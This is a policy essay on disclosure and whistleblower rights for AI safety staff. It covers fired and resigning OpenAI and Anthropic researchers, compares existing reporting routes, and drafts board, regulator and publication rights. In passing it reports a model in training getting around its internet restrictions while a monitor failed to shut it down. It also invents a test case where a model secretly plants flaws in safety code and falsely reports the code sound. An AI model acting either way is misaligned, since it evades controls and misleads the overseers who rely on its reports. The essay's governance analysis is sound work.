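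All three had recently posted about AI safety. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10%. Korbak had written on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy that Im allowed to say" so. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the researchers had also helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

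The three fired researchers denied mishandling information. They accused OpenAI of using a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On October 8 they published an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the decision.

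Korbak's September post gives OpenAI some support, since he had criticized the company openly and kept his job for a while. This fits a company that tolerates opinions but strictly controls information. It doesn't rule out a pretext, though, because a company that wanted to remove a critic could enforce its information rules more strictly against that person than against others.

Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what the information was, and OpenAI has not published it. According to ifanr, a Chinese technology site, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he wanted to know what type of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI could probably answer that without revealing the secret, for example by stating whether the material was about model design, security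 weaknesses or safety test results.

An inspector general accused of mishandling records could cite a law that requires the office to send its findings to Congress, but the three researchers had no similar duty to cite. If they did give an evaluator secrets without permission, the federal immunity would not have covered them, because an evaluator is neither a government official nor a lawyer.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson resign

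Other employees have resigned to speak more freely. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so he was not on a safety team. He announced his decision on X on September 8, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the post, which Harici (2026) reproduced. He accused both of racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives", which Nolan (2026) quoted in her headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

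Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). By then the post had more than 115 million views, a far larger audience than most audits get. Giving up the equity makes it hard to argue that he was promoting Anthropic for money, but it doesn't show that he was right about the risk.

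As quoted in the press, Coxon disclosed his own judgment and his account of what people building AI believed, including that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The coverage doesn't include test results, internal documents or a specific incident. Readers learned that an informed person was very worried, but they did not get the evidence they needed to decide whether to agree.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He was responsible for the safety reports on 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, ifanr reported. He announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, after three and a half years at the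 company.

Robinson argued that OpenAI's method of releasing models, finding problems and fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models improved. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thought AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning. "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

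OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Much of Robinson's evidence was already public. He cited the Hugging Face intrusion and a later failure that OpenAI had reported, in which a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it was designed to do. A less familiar detail was his statement, according to ifanr, that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. OpenAI could correct this specific claim about hiring without revealing a trade secret.

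The accounts of Robinson's essay don't mention OpenAI removing a finding from any of his 12 reports, or any argument over a draft. There may have been nothing important to mention, he may have thought the company's culture was the bigger problem, or he may have kept quiet about the drafts because he had promised confidentiality. Readers can't tell which, although he was probably in a better position than almost anyone to know what the reports left out.

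Resigning also ends a person's access to new evidence. An inspector general can publish a critical audit and return six months later to check whether the agency has fixed the problem, but Robinson can't inspect the monitoring that OpenAI has promised to improve. And the company loses an internal critic. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed several other departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams that summer, including that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Senior people leave companies for many reasons, so the public can learn very little about safety from an unexplained departure.

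Readers may distrust even an explanation from someone who has made money at the company. Some commenters on the forum Hacker News dismissed Robinson's essay for that reason, and others proposed that people who resign over safety should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That information would be useful, but it is a poor test of whether their claims are true. Another commenter replied that accusations of hypocrisy would only silence more people, since few employees without savings can afford to speak out.

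## Which disclosure rights could be written for AI safety staff

Jacob Coxon and David Robinson resigned so they could criticize their employers. AI companies and legislatures could give safety staff a right to report serious findings and keep their jobs. The rules for inspectors general, auditors and California's AI companies already contain most of the necessary provisions.

### Six features of five existing routes

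The table compares five ways to move a bad finding upward or outward. The last two columns both come from California's SB 53.

| | Seven-day letter | Section 10A | Anthropic's risk report | SB 53's internal channel | SB 53 disclosure to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Inspector general finds a particularly serious or flagrant problem | Auditor finds uncorrected lawbreaking that materially affects the accounts | Three to six months pass | Employee believes in good faith in a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Employee has reasonable cause to believe the same |
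| Recipient | Congressional committees, through the agency head | The board, then the SEC | The board and the trustees | Officers and directors, except those accused | The attorney general |
| Deadline | Seven calendar days | One business day for the company, one more for the auditor | "Promptly" after approval | Quarterly | None |
| Who can edit | Nobody, but the agency head may comment | The company may send a summary | Executives approve the text; staff feedback goes with it | Not stated | Nobody but the employee |
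| Proof of transmission | None required | Auditor gets a copy of the company's notice | None stated | Monthly updates to the employee, but no proof that directors were told | Employee sends it |
| Protection of the author | For most, 30 days' notice to Congress before removal | No private lawsuits over the report | Company promises no retaliation | Anonymity; a right to sue if the employee had reasonable cause | A right to sue over retaliation |

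No provision in the table is strong on every row. The seven-day letter best protects a report against editing, section 10A gives the best proof of delivery, and SB 53 gives the author the most protection. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard also suggests that the accused official shouldn't control the secure channel.

None of the five rules lets the author publish a finding over the organization's objection, although inspectors general can do that with an ordinary audit.

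### A failed test three weeks before release

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer finishes testing an unreleased model on April 5, 2027. The test checks whether the model will secretly sabotage safety software it is asked to write. In 12 of 200 runs, the model plants a hidden flaw and then reports that the code is sound. The researcher thinks the company shouldn't release the model until it understands why the model did this. On April 7, the executives decide that the scenario was so artificial that the model probably treated it as a puzzle, and they keep the release date of April 26.

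Both sides have a reasonable position. A 6% failure rate on a contrived test is weak evidence about ordinary use, but a test for hidden sabotage has to be somewhat contrived. The four sets of rules differ in who else hears about the disagreement before April 26.

Under a policy like Anthropic's, the next risk report is the only guaranteed way for the directors to hear about the result, though a director might hear sooner in conversation. If the last report came out on March 1, the next is due between June 1 and September 1, and the researcher would have to raise the result while colleagues were reviewing the draft. The researcher can't file a complaint, because the executives followed the procedure. OpenAI's published outline gives no date for telling its board committee about a rejected recommendation.

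California law doesn't require an incident report, because the company designed the test to elicit deception. If the researcher uses the internal channel on April 7 and the last quarterly briefing was on March 31, the directors might not hear about the test until June 30. The researcher could also write to the attorney general on April 7. To be legally protected, they would need reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a danger the law counts as catastrophic, which would be hard to infer from 12 bad runs. The company would publish a transparency report on April 26 with a summary of its risk assessments, but management would decide whether to mention the test and how to describe it.

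Suppose the researcher had an inspector general's power to send a seven-day letter, with a regulator in place of Congress. The researcher alone would decide that the result is serious and report it to the chief executive on April 5. The chief executive would have to forward the report to the regulator by April 12. The executives could give their view of the test in their comments, but this wouldn't delay the report.

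Section 10A wouldn't apply as written, since nobody has broken a law and the accounts are unaffected. If it were triggered by a safety concern instead of a legal one, the researcher would tell management on April 5 and write to the board on April 8, after the executives had declined to act. The company would have until the end of April 9 to notify the regulator. If the researcher had not received a copy of the notice by then, they would write to the regulator by the end of Monday, April 12.

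Both borrowed rules would therefore inform an outsider two weeks before the release. If the executives had stalled by promising on April 7 to look into the result, the section 10A deadlines might not have started before the model came out, but the seven days would have run anyway. However, a chief executive could withhold a seven-day letter without the researcher knowing, which the copy under section 10A prevents. A good rule would start its deadline at the same point as the seven-day letter and require a copy, as section 10A does.

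### A direct report to the board

The mildest right would let safety staff write to the board without going through management. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a team that does this routinely. Most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An internal audit team is separate from senior management and reports directly to the board. Its head tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports to it on the size of the risks.

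Schuett also suggests that the internal audit team could be a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees early signs of power-seeking in a model, but the research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The team could take the case to the directors without revealing secrets outside the company. Schuett concedes that internal auditors don't typically do this, and he sets no deadline for telling the board. The follow-up paper *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers the team's scope, access, staffing and frequency of audits, but leaves the division of work between internal audit and safety teams to future research.

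The essential terms of a board report could be:

1. A member of the safety staff may report any completed test or documented event that they reasonably believe shows a serious risk, if they think management's response is inadequate. Nobody needs to have broken a law or a policy.
2. The author sends the report to an independent committee of the board and to management at the same time. Management has three business days to add comments and may not change the text.
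3. The committee confirms receipt within one business day. It answers the author in writing within seven calendar days, and in any case before a release.
4. The company may not punish the author for the report. For a year afterward, it needs the committee's written consent to dismiss them.

In the invented case, the researcher would write on April 7, management's comments would be due on April 12, and the committee's answer would be due on April 14. The directors might well agree with the executives, but they would do so knowingly and with 12 days to spare.

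The consent rule in the fourth term exists because retaliation is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with it and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If a committee had to approve the dismissal, as some boards must approve the removal of an agency's inspector general, it would at least have to ask for the evidence.

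### What the White House accord could include

A company could adopt those four terms without any new law. The six that signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are about to set up bodies that could use them. Stan lists the dates they have since accepted. Besides forming a safety team and hiring an auditor, each company is to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

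None of these commitments lets the safety team go around management or protects its members from dismissal. The minimum standards could partly fill this gap. Since they cover technical controls, they could sensibly require staff to report failures of those controls by logging every failed safety test and sending the log to the board committee within a fixed number of days. A ban on dismissing the person who sent the log belongs in the committee's charter or in employment contracts rather than in a technical standard. A right to go to a regulator would fit even less well in such a standard, although a company could promise not to sue employees who went to one.

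The committee's first meeting is probably a better opportunity than the standards, because the committee could adopt a reporting rule for itself. But the companies have said only that they aim to hold that meeting by January 31.

Whatever they adopt will also be voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force. Until it does, an employee whose company ignored a standard could not enforce that standard under the accord.

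### A confidential report to a regulator

If the directors side with management, a researcher who still thinks the model is dangerous needs someone outside the company to report to. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies send different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models. Governments, other participating developers and independent experts would receive the results of safety tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities such as deception, and accounts of near misses. Reports to competitors could leave out the company's name, but governments would know it. Several of the paper's ten authors did this work at Google DeepMind, so the plan makes allowances for commercial secrecy.

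The sabotage result clearly belongs among the findings they want reported. But the company does the reporting, and executives who think a test is meaningless may honestly leave it out. Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which wouldn't catch an honest omission. They also leave open when a report is due. An employee's right to report would deal with the omission, and these terms would supply the deadline:

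1. The right arises when the board committee rejects a report or misses its seven-day deadline.
2. Within one business day, the company sends the regulator the original report, management's comments and the committee's answer, with a copy to the author. If no copy arrives, the author may send the report directly. If the author is the head of the safety team, they must.
3. The regulator, not the company, gives instructions for sending sensitive material.
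4. The report explains the result and the disagreement. It leaves out model weights, training methods and anything that would help someone cause harm, unless the regulator asks for them.
5. Nobody may sue or punish the author under trade-secret law, a contract or a company policy, even if no one has broken the law. Knowingly false reports lose this protection.

Like inspectors general, the head of the team has a duty to report, not just a right. In the invented case, after a rejection on April 14, the head would have to report to the regulator by the end of April 15, or the author could report directly on April 16. The regulator would have about ten days before the release to ask questions. It couldn't stop the release under these terms, although other laws might let it.

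Only a legislature can grant all of the fifth term. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate with colleagues from both parties, would grant much of it. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who take information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal a leading AI system, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

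That wording suits a disagreement with management, because the employee can report the inadequate response itself. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it also doesn't require a danger on the scale of SB 53's 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. An employee fired for reporting could get their job back, with double back pay and damages. They would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if it had not decided within 180 days. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

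The bill protects people who speak but doesn't oblige anyone to pass on, answer or act on what they say, so it would not replace the other four terms. AIWI says the bill could leave out evaluators a company hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) have drafted amendments to the bill's scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

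Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action after the bill went to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower protections, but it could override the three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If the draft became law, safety staff might gain a federal right to sue but lose California's internal channel.

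Other bills would create a better-equipped recipient for reports. The FRONTIER Act would send reports of critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, according to *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements. It would also require an annual independent audit of whether large developers follow the rules, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants something closer to an inspector general. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he backed "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" who would evaluate risks and report them.

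A draft of the SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. These evaluators could have found the 12 bad runs. The Commerce Secretary could also block a release, which no inspector general can do. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) rate the bill the strongest of the three they compare, and say that none of the three would override stronger state laws. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and one Republican supports it so far. An employee's right to report would still be useful with evaluators on site, because evaluators can only assess the tests they run or hear about.

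### A public summary after 90 days

Publication would be the most contentious of these rights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a model, although it is for outside auditors rather than employees. The board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would attest to its fairness. If the company and auditor disagreed about what to remove, they would go to arbitration or, once one exists, a standard-setting body. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor would record the company's objections and the replies to them.

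The attestation is the most useful idea here, because an auditor who has read the full report would notice an omission and could refuse to sign. The six companies in the White House accord are already hiring auditors and could assign them the attestation.

A publication right for safety staff could have these terms:

1. Ninety days after the regulator receives a report, the head of the safety team publishes a summary of no more than a page. It states what the team tested, what happened, whether management agreed and what the company did about it.
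2. The company may remove words only for the reasons that SB 53 allows, and must mark and explain each cut.
3. The outside auditor attests that the summary is fair or explains why it isn't.
4. If the company and the team disagree about a cut, an arbitrator decides. The rest of the summary appears on time.
5. The company's reply appears with the summary and can't delay it. The author stays anonymous unless they choose otherwise.
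6. The regulator may postpone publication once, by up to 90 days, if it would expose a weakness that the company has not yet fixed.

If the regulator received the sabotage report on April 15, the summary would appear on July 14, when the model had already been on sale for 79 days. That would be too late to influence the release, but customers would still learn about the disagreement, and other researchers would have a reason to repeat the test. The executives might also reason more carefully in April if they knew that readers would see their reasoning in July.

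Ninety days is a guess at a fair compromise. Three days, the limit for an inspector general's audit, would leave no time to fix a flaw, and early accounts of a technical failure often contain mistakes, as Hugging Face's corrections showed. Disclosure after a year would be close to useless, because the company would probably have replaced the model.

### Would colleagues still talk to safety staff?

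Schuett expects some executives and senior researchers to find internal audit annoying, and to resist it if they fear it will expose flaws in their own work. An engineer who knows that a colleague on the safety team can write to a regulator may also stop sharing half-formed doubts. Kolt and colleagues raise a more damaging possibility, that a legal duty to disclose test results could discourage companies from running rigorous tests at all.

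The draft terms reduce the first problem by covering only completed tests and documented events, which excludes casual remarks. Reports also don't have to name the engineer whose code failed. For the second problem, a company could register its planned tests in advance, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits, so that canceled tests would still be on record. Some people would still be more guarded with safety staff, which is a real drawback. But safety staff who hear everything and can't report any of it beyond management don't protect the public much either.

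### Leaks and misuse

A report about a dangerous capability is itself dangerous if it reaches the wrong person. Kolt and colleagues list interception by malicious actors and misuse by the intended recipients among the main obstacles to their plan. They propose sending each recipient only the information it needs, and the draft terms do the same. The directors, who already have access to the company's secrets, see the most. The regulator receives the result, plus the method if it asks for it, and the public receives a single page.

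For most findings, the conclusion is much less useful to an attacker than the method. Publishing that a model sometimes hides flaws in code, for example, doesn't teach anyone how to make it do so. But for a few findings, announcing that a certain attack works would tell people where to look. The regulator's power to postpone publication is meant for these. After 180 days, a weakness that the company still hadn't fixed would become public unless the company could justify redacting it.

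Lawful channels might reduce leaks, since an employee with a protected way to report has less reason to call a journalist. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The letter shows that some insiders felt they had no good alternative to going public, but not that they would have stayed quiet if they had had a protected channel.

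### False alarms

The executives in the invented case may be right that the model was solving a puzzle, and safety researchers will sometimes misread a test. Under these terms, a mistake at the first stage takes up a few hours of the directors' time. The report can't stop a release, and the directors receive management's explanation with it. Auditors can also be mistaken, and section 10A already gives them immunity whether or not they are correct.

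Many weak reports would be worse, because directors would stop reading them. Auditors and intelligence employees rarely use their reporting procedures, which suggests that a small number of reports is more likely. Those procedures have narrower triggers than the board report proposed here, so AI companies should expect relatively more reports. If the committee published the number of reports each year and how many led to changes, outsiders could see whether the threshold for reporting was too low.

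Publication comes last because a false alarm in public could do lasting commercial harm. By July 14 the company would have had more than three months to rerun the test. If the sabotage disappeared in a more realistic setting, the summary would have to include that result.

### A regulator that can't judge the report

Many government offices have few people who could tell a worrying sabotage test result from a badly designed test. Kolt and colleagues want recipients of disclosures to have good information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. They say governments would need to develop this new capacity, which California's emergency office has only begun to do.

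This is a stronger objection to the regulator report than any fear of leaks. An office without experts that received the report ten days before a release could do little more than acknowledge it. But a regulator can be useful without settling a scientific dispute. It can ask why the executives rejected the result, whether the company has seen similar behavior before and whether anyone outside has looked at the data. It could also hire independent specialists, whom Kolt and colleagues already include as recipients. The report would also create a dated record, so the company couldn't claim that nobody had warned it if the model later sabotaged a customer's software.

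Sending reports to more than one recipient would also help. Under the Great American AI Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive all non-public information that companies produced under its transparency, auditing and verification rules, according to a June document from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A state official could then notice something a federal office had missed. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so it would be sensible to add only offices that can store the reports securely.

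### Staff who own shares

A disclosure right is of little use to safety staff who can't afford to exercise it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Even if the company makes no threat, a researcher whose savings are in its shares loses money when a warning delays a profitable model. This financial pressure to stay quiet will probably grow at Anthropic and OpenAI as they prepare to sell shares to the public.

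Grassley's bill would help employees after a dismissal, though perhaps not enough. It would double back pay but has no explicit provision for unvested shares, which can be worth more than a salary at AI companies. A court might include the shares in damages, but an employee deciding whether to speak can't be sure it will. A law could remove the doubt by requiring shares to keep vesting while a retaliation case continues and by voiding any agreement that takes back equity because of a protected report.

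Neither rule would help when a researcher stays silent because the company's shares are doing well. The duty on the head of the safety team would help somewhat, since that person's silence would break a rule. Companies could also pay the head of the team in cash rather than shares, as governments pay inspectors general. The outside auditor should own no shares in the company and could interview researchers in private, so that a finding could reach the board even if nobody on the staff wanted to send it.
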